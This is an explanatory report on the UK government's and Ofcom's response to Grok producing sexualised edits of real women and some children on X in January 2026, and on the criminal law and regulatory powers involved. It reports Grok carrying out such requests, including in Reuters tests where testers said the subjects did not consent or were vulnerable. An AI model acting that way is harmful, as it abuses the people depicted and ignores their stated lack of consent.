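# The UK government's response to sexualised Grok images on X, January 2026

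## What Grok did, what ministers said and what X changed

Grok is an AI chatbot that can also make pictures. Elon Musk's company xAI develops it and owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. From late December 2025, X users had Grok edit photographs of real women and some children to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. By mid-January 2026, British ministers had promised to support the communications regulator if it sought to block X, signed the order that would bring an offence of creating such images into force, and committed to banning software built to make them. X restricted Grok's image editing on the network twice in the same fortnight.

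The regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal and harmful content. Provisions passed by Parliament do not always take effect immediately, and ministers often set the commencement date later. The offence of creating intimate images without consent was not yet in force when the pictures began to spread.

### How the editing worked

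Users could alter a photograph on X without any skill or special software by replying to it, tagging the Grok account and typing a request such as "put her in a bikini". The account then posted the altered picture publicly in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it.

Users usually called on Grok under other people's posts. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of them asked for an image. About 95% of the mentions were in replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. Bouchaud also documented teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users added sexual requests underneath, and Grok carried out both.

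Users can reach the Grok chatbot by tagging its account in a post on X, by opening a conversation in X's Grok tab, or by using xAI's separate Grok website or app. Pictures made on the website or app stay private until someone shares them. X Internet Unlimited Company provides the social network in the UK, while xAI provides the standalone service. Much of what ministers demanded and X announced in January applies to only one of these routes.

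### The estimates of scale

Outside researchers had to work from what the Grok account posted, and their figures differ largely because they counted different things.

For the earliest estimate, Bouchaud took a second collection, of 20,000 images that the account generated over the same eight days, and used Google's Gemini model to describe each one. Of these, 53% showed somebody in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. Gemini also classified 2% of the images as showing a person of 18 or younger. News reports often repeated the 2% figure, which is easy to misread because it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked this group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the collection.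 Bouchaud did not claim that the findings applied beyond the data, which ended just as the surge began.

The surge followed a post on 31 December in which Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. The three New York Times reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and then reviewed a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women, in effect counting whatever the second model flagged as sexual.

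The largest figure, three million, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them as sexualised and found 101 that probably showed children, according to the table The Decoder reprinted. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives about 3.0 million sexualised images and 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

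CCDH used a broad definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It covered photorealistic pictures of a person in sexual positions or situations, or in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", as well as imagery of sexual fluids. An ordinary beach picture would qualify. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both edits of real photographs and images of fictional people generated from text descriptions. It also gave no figure for how many images lacked the subject's consent. The three million figure is therefore an estimate of revealing or sexual pictures and can't be read as a count of victims or crimes.

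The order of magnitude looks reliable. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day. The New York Times estimate works out at 200,000 a day and CCDH's at about 270,000.

The most serious allegation, about children, has a separate origin. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is the British charity that classifies child sexual abuse imagery and reports it to the police. In the first full week of January its chief executive, Kerry Smith, told Henrys, in *Elon Musk must urgently deal with Grok*, that the public had sent in reports about Grok on X but that "so far, we have not seen any imagery which crosses the legal threshold". On 8 January the charity announced that it had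 found other images. IWF's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that users of a dark web forum boasted of using Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, to make sexualised and topless pictures of girls aged 11 to 13. Analysts judged these criminal under UK law. Capital Business' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI appears to have made child sexual imagery*, citing a BBC report, says they placed the pictures in Category C, the lowest legal grade of severity.

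The images that the IWF called criminal came from a forum outside X, and the link to Grok rested on the forum users' boasts and the analysts' view that it "appears" to have made them. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the IWF considered this material clearly illegal, unlike anything it had found from Grok on X. The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, blurred this distinction in Parliament four days later, when she cited the IWF's "children as young as 11" just after describing what had "circulated on X".

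### From Ofcom's first contact to X's announcement

In its first official response, on Saturday 3 January, X put the responsibility on users. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* quotes its safety team warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The team announced no change to the chatbot.

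Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in the UK. In her first statement, on the Tuesday, Kendall called the images "absolutely appalling, and unacceptable in decent society", told X to deal with them urgently and backed Ofcom to take whatever enforcement action it thought necessary. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had also written to both companies by 7 January to ask how they were complying with data protection law, according to its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (2026).

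Overnight on 8–9 January, X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, whose names and payment details it holds. The Prime Minister's spokesman said the change turned the making of unlawful images "into a premium service" and was "insulting the victims of misogyny and sexual violence", according to a Press Association report published by LBC as *Technology Secretary threatens to block UK access to X over Grok deepfakes*. He also said the change proved that X could move swiftly when it wanted to.

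Kendall went further the same day. In DSIT's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (2026), she reminded xAI that the Online Safety Act includes a power to block services in the UK, and said that if Ofcom decided to use it "they will have our full support". The threat made headlines abroad, but it would be up to Ofcom to seek a blocking order from a court, so a minister could offer only political support. She also wanted to hear about Ofcom's next steps "in days not weeks".

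The Liberal Democrats called for an immediate block on X and a criminal investigation by the National Crime Agency. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative shadow business secretary, opposed banning or boycotting X. The US Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna threatened legislation to sanction the Prime Minister and "Britain as a whole" if the UK banned X.

X replied by Ofcom's deadline, and xAI replied separately. On Monday 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X and continued to assess whether xAI's provision of Grok raised questions under the Act. Kendall spoke in the House of Commons that day. The official text, *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026), describes the subscriber limit as "monetising abuse" and says that Ofcom's investigation "must not take months and months". It also promises a new offence for companies that supply nudification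 tools and says the creation offence will come into force "this week". Ministers signed the order that Thursday, and the creation offence took effect on 6 February.

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, was blunter with his own MPs that evening. The Independent's *UK Grok ban live* (2026) reports that he told them, "If X cannot control Grok, we will."

On Wednesday 14 January his tone changed a little. He called the conduct of Grok and X "disgusting and shameful", then said he had heard that morning that X was moving towards "full compliance with UK law" (Hansard, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). He welcomed this, if true, and said the government would not back down.

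Musk wrote the same day that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that the chatbot would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that any lapse came from "adversarial hacking" of its prompts. His denial covered only nudity, but most of the pictures at issue on X showed people in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothes. Late that evening X published its new restrictions.

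### What X restricted, and what testers could still make

In the announcement quoted by Social Media Today, X said it had put technical measures in place to stop the Grok account from altering pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Two further rules covered subscriptions and geography.

| Route to Grok | What X said it would stop | For which users | In which countries |
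|---|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | Editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing | All, including subscribers | No limit stated |
| Grok account on X | Any creation or editing of images | Those who do not pay | No limit stated |
| Grok account and Grok tab on X | Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire | All | Only "where it's illegal" |
| Standalone Grok website and app | Nothing | – | – |

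X did not list the countries in the third row. A geoblock of this kind denies a feature to people who appear to be in a given country, but they can get round it with a VPN, which makes their connection seem to come from somewhere else. In the UK, creating such an image did not become an offence until 6 February, so whether the country counted on 14 January as a place "where it's illegal" depended on how X read British law.

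Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* reported gaps in the restrictions within a day. Its reporter could still access image generation with a free account through the Grok tab on X. On the standalone site, Grok produced an image of Musk in a bikini when asked and was ready to remove the bikini.

Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it would still produce leotards and one-piece swimsuits. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to Bouchaud's report, found that the share of the account's images showing minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January, the day before X's announcement and the day itself. Charging for access would reduce the number of pictures but need not change their mix, so X had probably tightened its filters before the announcement.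 The follow-up also describes far more explicit output from the website and app, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the researchers were still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people they suspected were minors.

Reuters ran the most systematic test, reported in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person had not agreed, was shy, or had suffered abuse as a child. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the purpose was to degrade the person.

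In a second round on 27 and 28 January, 29 of 43 prompts succeeded, and the success rate fell from 82% to 67%. Reuters could not tell whether the fall reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or chance, and with batches this small, chance could plausibly explain it. The comparison with competitors is firmer, because identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama produced no images. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test measures how often Grok would sexualise a real person against that person's stated wishes. It does not establish how many of the images would have broken British law.

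Ofcom called X's announcement "a welcome development" on 15 January and kept its investigation open. Starmer was "glad" of the announcement and said "we're not going to let this go".

### Whether British pressure caused the change

Downing Street sources called X's move a "vindication" of the Prime Minister's tough stance, according to LBC's *Legislation to ban non-consensual sexual images signed amid Grok AI backlash*. The dates give the claim some support, and X evidently wanted to satisfy the UK authorities. X introduced the subscriber limit within hours of Ofcom's deadline and the wider restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Starmer also knew on the morning of 14 January that a change was under way, well before the public did, and he described it in terms of UK law.

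X was also under pressure from other governments that week. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of X's announcement. The European Commission was pressing X to remove the feature, Australia's online safety regulator had sent questions about safeguards, and Canada had asked for details. Like the British government, the Commission knew of X's plans before they became public. X has not said which of these pressures led it to act, and the answer cannot be inferred from the order of events.

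Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, whereas Kendall was threatening the whole social network, which she said had 19 million people on it in the UK. That is a reason to think the British threat influenced X, but it is an inference from the company's incentives, and no document or witness from inside X supports it.

The scope of the restrictions is slight evidence that X was not acting only to satisfy British law. X's rule against editing real people into revealing clothing was not limited to the UK. Ofcom had stated on 12 January that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to limit what people in other countries can see, so X could have satisfied British law by geoblocking the feature in the UK alone.

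## Which images are criminal, and who commits the offence

Kendall told MPs on 12 January that the images on X were illegal, which was true of some of them. Separate sections of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 cover sharing, creating and requesting AI-made intimate images of adults, but only the sharing offence was in force that month. Older statutes cover sexual images of children.

| Act | Provision | In force in January 2026? | Longest prison term |
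|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing or threatening to share an intimate image | Section 66B | Yes, since 31 January 2024 | Six months; two years for threats, or for sharing to humiliate or for sexual gratification |
| Creating a purported intimate image of an adult | Section 66E | No | Six months |
| Requesting a purported intimate image of an adult | Section 66F | No | Six months |
| Making or possessing an indecent image of a child | Protection of Children Act 1978; Criminal Justice Act 1988 | Yes | Ten years for making, five for possessing |

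The three adult offences apply in England and Wales. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, notes that Scotland has consulted on similar offences of creating and requesting images (Bailie, 2026).

For images of children, the test is whether the picture is "indecent", and consent is generally no defence. In 1994 Parliament extended the 1978 Act to computer-made pictures that look like photographs. *What does the law have to say about Grok, digital undressing* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, calls it uncertain whether this law is clear enough to enforce. That seems too cautious, since the IWF's analysts had no difficulty classing the dark web pictures as criminal, and the victims minister, Davies-Jones, told a Commons committee chair in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026)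 that making an indecent image of anyone under 18 is an offence.

### What an "intimate state" includes

The adult offences share one definition of an "intimate state", in section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. An image meets it if it shows all or part of a person's exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, or shows the person using the toilet or doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual.

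A body part counts as "exposed" if it is naked, visible through wet or transparent clothing, or covered only by underwear. It also counts if it is behind a hand, an object or a digital blur, as long as the hidden area is no larger than underwear would typically cover. There is an exception for anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", but this does not cover breastfeeding.

An edit that puts a woman in underwear or a see-through dress therefore meets the definition. An ordinary opaque bikini probably does not, because swimwear isn't underwear and the rule about hidden body parts expressly excludes clothing the person is wearing. A small bikini may still bare part of a breast or buttock, which on a literal reading is exposure, but people see that on any beach, so the exception applies. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who has helped draft legislation on pornographic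 deepfakes, reached the same conclusion in January, writing in *Elon Musk’s Grok must stop facilitating abuse* (McGlynn, 2026) that underwear could be unlawful "but not bikinis".

A large share of the pictures that caused the outrage may have been lawful to make and share, because the typical request was "put her in a bikini". The published estimates of scale do not separate bikinis from underwear, so the share cannot be calculated from them. X's rule of 14 January covers bikinis and is therefore stricter than the criminal law.

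An image of a woman in a bikini can still be unlawful. McGlynn adds that a series of prompts can build up a clearly sexual scenario, and the image then counts as intimate whatever the woman is wearing. In *Grok around and find out. Or not*, the barrister Peykova (2026) considers the law to cover an image made by telling Grok to replace a woman's outfit with dental floss. That seems right, since floss exposes what underwear would cover, which people don't ordinarily see in public.

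Context is harder to account for. If a user takes a woman's portrait from her employer's website and has Grok put her in a bikini at her desk, the humiliation comes largely from the setting. But the statutory test is whether the thing shown is of a kind ordinarily seen in public, and a bikini is. Under the wording, it does not matter whether she would ever have worn one at her desk.

Kendall said that pictures of women "in bikinis, tied up and gagged, with bruises, covered in blood" were illegal, but not all of them clearly meet the definition. If the woman in such a picture wears a bikini or ordinary clothes, the image is intimate only if a reasonable person would consider what she is doing sexual. A court could well find that ropes and a gag meet this test, because they suggest bondage. Images that show only bruises and blood are violent, but probably fall outside the definition. The shadow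 technology secretary described the statute more accurately than Kendall in telling MPs that "some of this imagery sits in a legal grey area" (Hansard, *Social Media*, 2026).

Parliament has since dealt with one of these marginal cases. McGlynn writes that users had asked Grok to put semen-like substances on women's faces, and that one such picture was reportedly viewed 30 million times. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to share a photograph, or an image that looks like one, which has or appears to have semen on it, even if the woman is not in an intimate state. The offence covers sharing only, and had no start date as of July 2026. Writing about the bill in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) also promised a call for evidence on misogynistic images that existing offences may miss. The government has since opened one, according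 to Family Law's *Government seeks evidence on emerging forms of online image-based abuse*.

### The elements of creating and requesting

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added both new offences to the 2003 Act. Section 66E makes it an offence to intentionally create a purported intimate image of another person without their consent, unless the creator reasonably believes they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film of the person, which excludes cartoons, but must not be solely a real photograph or film. It must also appear to show an adult. An image meets this last requirement if the predominant impression is of someone aged 18 or over, even if some of the physical features are those of a child.

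Consent can be specific or general. A court decides whether a belief in consent was reasonable by looking at all the circumstances, including any steps the accused took to find out. Posting a holiday picture on X is not consent to an edit of it. The prosecution does not have to prove any motive, so the offence is easier to prove than the more serious forms of sharing, which require an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification.

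The accused has a defence if they can prove a "reasonable excuse" for creating the image. The Act does not define the term. It requires the government to review how the defence works and publish a report within two years of commencement, by February 2028.

Only magistrates can try the offence. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both, and the court can also take away the image and the phone or computer that holds it. Magistrates' cases must normally start within six months of the offence, which would be too soon for many victims who discover a deepfake late. Parliament therefore set a longer limit for creating or requesting a deepfake, under which the prosecutor must bring the charge within three years of the offence and within six months of learning of sufficient evidence.

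Section 66E exempts some edits of photographs that were already intimate. Changing the background of a nude photograph is not "creating" an intimate image, because the edit reveals nothing new. An edit does count as creating if it shows an intimate body part or act that the original did not, or adds another person. The wording is less clear where a user starts with a picture of a woman in underwear and has the underwear removed. The definition already treats breasts under a bra as exposed, so a defendant could argue that the edit shows nothing new in law. The better reading is surely that bare skin is new. Either way, sharing the edited picture without her consent would come under section 66B.

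Section 66F makes it an offence to intentionally request a purported intimate image of someone who does not consent to the request. The request can be general or specific, and it can be made without words, through conduct that could reasonably be taken as a request. A second form of the offence covers asking that any such image include or leave out something in particular. This form fits the threads on X where one user asked Grok to undress a woman and others replied with refinements, and each of those users can be guilty separately.

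A user can commit the offence even if Grok refuses the request, because the offence is complete "regardless of whether the purported intimate image is created". But the request must be for an *intimate* image. If a user asks for an opaque bikini and Grok produces a transparent one, it is unclear whether the user intended to request or create that image.

### Whether a prompt to a chatbot is a request

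Section 66F describes a request "directed to a particular person or persons", or one made available to one or more persons or to people generally, and Grok is not a person. Some descriptions of the offence imply a human recipient. Davies-Jones wrote of "asking someone else" to create a deepfake, and Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, written before Parliament passed the offence, referred to a request to "another person".

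Lawyers who have considered chatbots still mostly treat a prompt as a request. McGlynn refers to asking "a program such as Grok". *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?*, by the criminal defence firm Lawtons, includes people who ask an AI or use a nudification app. Mills & Reeve asks whether the user or Grok creates the image, then concludes that section 66F would apply to the user either way. None of them explains how a prompt satisfies the reference to persons.

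Whether a prompt counts as a request under the offence may depend on how the user reached Grok. A reply on X that tags the Grok account is visible to anyone who opens the thread, so the user has made the request available to people generally, which fits the statute's wording well. A prompt typed into the standalone app or the private Grok tab reaches no human reader. A prosecutor could still argue that the user directed it to xAI, because English statutes normally count a company as a person. It would be simpler to charge the user with creating the image under section 66E and treat Grok as a tool, much as a court would treat Photoshop.

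That alternative fails if Grok refuses a private prompt, because the user has then created nothing. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, attempting an offence that only magistrates can try is generally not a crime. The case would then depend entirely on whether xAI counts as the person asked. The courts do not appear to have ruled on any of this.

### The user or the company

Musk held that users bear the responsibility. *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* (Fedorczyk, 2026) reports that on 3 January Musk gave the same warning as X's safety team, that people who had Grok make illegal content would be treated as if they had uploaded it. News coverage such as Lacsina's *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable* took this as a statement about legal liability. Kendall said that sharing intimate images without consent is a criminal offence "for individuals, and for platforms".

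The offences are aimed mainly at the individual who asks for, creates or shares an image, as Musk said, but much of that conduct did not yet carry the consequences he described. On 3 January a user in England could have Grok make a nude deepfake of an adult, keep it private and commit neither of the new offences. On X it was also unclear who had shared an image, because the user typed the request and the Grok account posted the picture. The sharing offence covers anyone who makes an image available "by any means". A prosecutor could therefore argue that a user who tags the account, knowing it will reply in public, has shared the image, while a defendant would argue that Grok shared it.

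Kendall's claim about platforms does not match the text of the sharing offence. Under section 66D, the provider of an internet service "by means of which" someone shares an image is not regarded as a person who shares it. X's regulatory obligations come from the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to deal with illegal content under that Act, but a breach does not make X guilty of the user's crime. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told Kendall in the same debate that the Act had been designed "without making platforms responsible for content that they share".

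The exemption suits a company that carries its users' posts. In January, a chatbot owned by the same company generated the images and posted them from its own account. The wording of section 66D still seems to protect X, though a court might hesitate to apply it to material that the provider's own software generated.

No such exemption protects a company that *creates* an image. Section 66E uses section 66D's definition of an intimate state but not its protection for internet services. The obstacle to prosecuting xAI is proving that the company intentionally created an intimate image of a particular woman, when its software had answered a stranger's prompt without any employee seeing it. Peykova found a "notable regulatory and liability gap" for the people who design and develop AI tools, and the later offence of supplying a generator was meant to fill it.

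The general offences of encouraging or assisting a crime offer a narrower route to liability. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026 explain that two of those offences cannot be based on requesting an image under section 66F. The 2025 Act makes no similar exclusion for creating an image under section 66E. In theory, a company could therefore be liable for assisting its users, but the prosecutor would have to prove what the company believed those users would do.

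Victims can also sue. Peykova points to claims for misuse of private information, which may cover fake images because courts consider whether information is private, not whether it is true. She warns that such cases are complex and often too expensive for victims. Computer Weekly reports that the Labour MP Jess Asato has brought a data protection case against xAI. Her lawyers say it will determine what duties the company breached in handling the data behind the deepfakes. Such civil claims can hold the company liable without proof of criminal intent.

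Fedorczyk, who researches AI and criminal justice at Oxford, objects to Musk's position on different grounds. She asks why it is so easy to make Grok produce the content if it is illegal. Punishing users afterwards does not change Grok's design, so she argues for safeguards that prevent it from making the images.

### Why the offence came too late for January's images

Parliament passed the creation and request offences in June 2025, but on 9 January 2026 DSIT was still promising to bring them into force "in the coming weeks". On 15 January Davies-Jones signed an order setting 6 February as the start date. Creating such images was therefore not yet an offence on 12 January, when Kendall told MPs that people who did so "are committing a criminal offence".

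Criminal offences do not apply to conduct before they come into force, so nobody can be guilty under section 66E or 66F of creating or requesting an image in January. The confusion extended beyond Parliament. Fedorczyk wrote on 14 January that users were "now committing a criminal offence", but Peykova correctly wrote on 19 January that creating such images was still legal.

In the Lords on 14 January, peers asked why the government had taken so long to bring the offence into force (Hansard, *Social Media*, 2026). The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones complained that it had held the power to do so "for months". The Conservative Baroness Owen, who had led the campaign for the offence, said she and survivors had been asking for it to start since June. The crossbencher Baroness Kidron replied "We foresaw it" when the minister called the deepfakes shocking.

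The record largely supports her. *Grok Was Not an Accident*, by SWGfL, the charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, lists warnings from peers throughout 2025, including one from Owen on 27 November about sexual content from chatbots. In March 2025, the Commons Women and Equalities Committee asked the government to treat the use of nudification apps as the creation of intimate images without consent. Ministers accepted the recommendation in full in May, but promised only an update "in due course". In early January, Big Issue asked the Ministry of Justice whether the new offence would start in the first half of 2026, but got no answer before publishing *Grok is flooding X with sexualised images*.

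The government explained the timing on 19 January, in reply to a written question. Levitt (2026), in *Intimate Image Abuse*, said that ministers set start dates by regulation to allow time to manage the effects on the criminal justice system and prepare for enforcement. She described the 21 days between signature and commencement as standard for new offences. That accounts for the three weeks after 15 January, but her explanation for the seven months before is weak because she did not say what preparation remained. Ministers signed the order six days after saying "coming weeks", which suggests that little preparation remained.

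Mills & Reeve says commencement was already due in the winter of 2025–26, so the scandal may have brought it forward by only weeks. An earlier date would have made many January requests from users in England and Wales criminal. But it may not have deterred many people, since sharing was already an offence and that plainly did not stop them. SWGfL says no single measure would have prevented the episode.

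### Priority status and the search for suspects

Kendall also promised to make creating and requesting such images priority offences under the Online Safety Act. Hanson and Levitt explain that services must remove any illegal content once they know of it, but for priority offences they must also take steps to keep users from encountering it. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes the new duty in the same way. The change needed legislation and took effect through the Crime and Policing Act on 29 June 2026, more than five months after Kendall announced it.

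The priority designation adds fairly little for finished pictures, because sharing an intimate image without consent was already a priority offence. It probably adds more by covering requests. A public post that asks Grok to undress a real woman can now count as priority illegal content, even if Grok produces no picture.

There appears to be no public report of a charge or conviction under section 66E or 66F over a Grok image as of early December 2026. *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), an October article by an outside contributor to IBTimes UK, reports that several police investigations into Grok deepfakes had stalled because officers could not identify anonymous users, obtain data from X or pursue suspects abroad. A new offence solves none of these problems. Section 66F applies wherever the person asked to create the image is, but this does not help police find whoever made the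 request.

It is probably too late to prosecute some of January's cases. The basic sharing offence still had the ordinary six-month limit, so prosecutors had to start those cases by July. The Crime and Policing Act will extend the three-year limit to basic sharing, but that provision had no start date as of July. Sharing to humiliate or for sexual gratification has no such deadline, though prosecutors must prove the motive. For images that users created or requested on or after 6 February, charges remain possible until at least February 2029, provided the prosecutor acts within six months of receiving sufficient evidence.

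## What Ofcom can require of X, and when it can seek a block

To enforce X's duties under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom has to show that the company's precautions were inadequate. It does not have to prove a crime or find the anonymous user behind a prompt. Nearly eleven months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not announced whether it thought X's precautions were inadequate.

### The duties on X

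X is a "user-to-user service" under the Online Safety Act 2023, meaning that people can encounter what other users post there. Section 9 requires the provider to assess how likely users are to encounter illegal content on the service and how likely people are to use it to commit priority offences. The assessment must consider which features raise the risk and how fast content can spread. The provider must also carry out a new assessment before making any significant change to the service's design or operation.

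Letting anyone edit a stranger's photograph by replying to it looks like a significant change, but it is not publicly known whether X assessed the risk beforehand. Someone asked Ofcom in January whether X had submitted its risk assessment. Ofcom replied in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it held the information but could not lawfully disclose it. Companies have to send Ofcom their assessments only if it formally asks for them.

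Section 10 then requires the provider to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering priority illegal content, which already included sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent. The provider must also minimise how long such content stays up, and take down any illegal content swiftly once it knows of it. The measures can extend to the design of features. What is proportionate depends partly on the provider's size and capacity, so X must do more than a small forum.

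Some of these duties cover only the risks that the company identified in its own latest assessment, so a careless assessment could narrow them. Section 134 lets Ofcom treat a risk of serious harm as though the company had identified it, if Ofcom finds that the assessment is inadequate and that the company has not controlled the risk.

Ofcom judges a platform's systems. It describes itself as "not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. X would therefore not necessarily breach the Act if some illegal pictures got through, but it could do so even if it deleted every picture that users reported. In January X said it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Those steps address the duty to take content down, but not the duty to keep people from seeing it in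 the first place.

### Why the Act misses most private images

On a social network, the illegal-content duties apply to "user-generated content". A picture posted by the Grok account probably qualifies, because section 55 of the Online Safety Act 2023 includes content that a user generates with "software or an automated tool applied by the user", and someone who tags Grok and asks for an edit is applying a tool. The Grok account itself is probably not a user, because a bot can count as one only if the provider does not control it. X might argue that the account's posts are the company's own publications, but under section 55, content that qualifies as user-generated does not count as the provider's.

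Ofcom had taken a similar view shortly before the scandal. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that AI-made content which users share on a social network comes under the same rules as content made by people. It also lists three conditions under which a chatbot escapes the Act entirely:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- the chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases to answer;
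- it cannot generate pornographic content.

The Act covers a chatbot only for the activities that bring it within scope. If it searches the web, its provider has duties over the search results. If it can make pornography, the provider must check that users are adults. Neither duty requires the provider to stop an adult from privately making an illegal picture of a real woman.

On 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it was therefore "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornographic material. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, overstates the announcement as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

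Ofcom could potentially act against xAI for letting a 15-year-old see Grok's pornography, but not for letting an adult use Grok to make a fake nude of a colleague. The adult would be committing an offence from 6 February. If they posted the picture on X, X's duties would apply to it. Ministers took powers over chatbots later in 2026 to deal with this gap.

The duties are less clear for the Grok tab on X, because it is private but belongs to a regulated service. Ofcom's general position suggests that a picture made there is outside the illegal-content duties until someone shares it. But creating an intimate image became a priority offence in June, and since then there has been a reasonable argument that the duties apply even if nobody shares the picture. Section 10 also requires X to reduce the risk of people using its service to commit priority offences, and its wording does not depend on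 anyone else seeing the result.

### From an information request to a fine

Ofcom begins an investigation by gathering evidence, which it can compel companies to supply. It sent X the first legally binding requests in the week after it opened the case. A company that answers late, incompletely or inaccurately can face a fine for that alone.

X has contested this kind of demand in a case separate from the Grok investigation. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports that on 30 October the three companies lost a High Court challenge to Ofcom notices from February. The notices sought detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. A win would have given X an argument against Ofcom's requests in the Grok investigation too.

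If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has breached a duty, it can issue a provisional notice of contravention. Under section 130 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the notice must name the duty and give reasons, and it may propose a fine or steps to remedy the breach. The company then has a set period to respond with arguments and evidence. After that, Ofcom either drops the matter or issues a final "confirmation decision", which can include a fine, required steps, both or neither. The steps can concern only the service in the UK or its effect on UK users. The company can appeal. If it ignores the required steps, Ofcom can ask a court for an injunction.

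Schedule 13 of the Online Safety Act 2023 sets the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater. For a company with qualifying worldwide revenue of £1.5 billion, the maximum would be £150 million. The £18 million figure matters only for companies with qualifying revenue below £180 million.

Qualifying revenue is less than total revenue. Ofcom counts only a firm's global revenue from the relevant parts of its regulated services, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025). Where several companies in a group are jointly liable, it uses the group's qualifying revenue. Meta is challenging the method of calculation in the High Court, which held a hearing in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*). There appears to be no judgment yet, and the outcome could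 also change the maximum fine for X.

An actual fine may be far below the maximum. Ofcom must keep it proportionate to the failure and no higher than the amount in the provisional notice, and must consider any steps the company has taken to comply. X's January restrictions could therefore reduce a fine. When Ofcom opened the case, it had issued only six fines under the Act, and it highlighted a £1 million penalty against a pornography company as the first of that size.

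### What a court must find before a block

A block is one of the Act's business disruption measures, all of which Ofcom must seek from a court. By blocking X, politicians meant an access restriction order, which is aimed at companies that give people access to a service. Ofcom can also seek a service restriction order, which is aimed at companies that support the service. Both orders have interim versions for urgent cases.

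| Order | Who must act | What the court must find about the breach | What it must find about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service restriction | Payment firms, advertising networks, search engines | It has happened and is continuing | The order is appropriate to prevent harm and proportionate to the risk |
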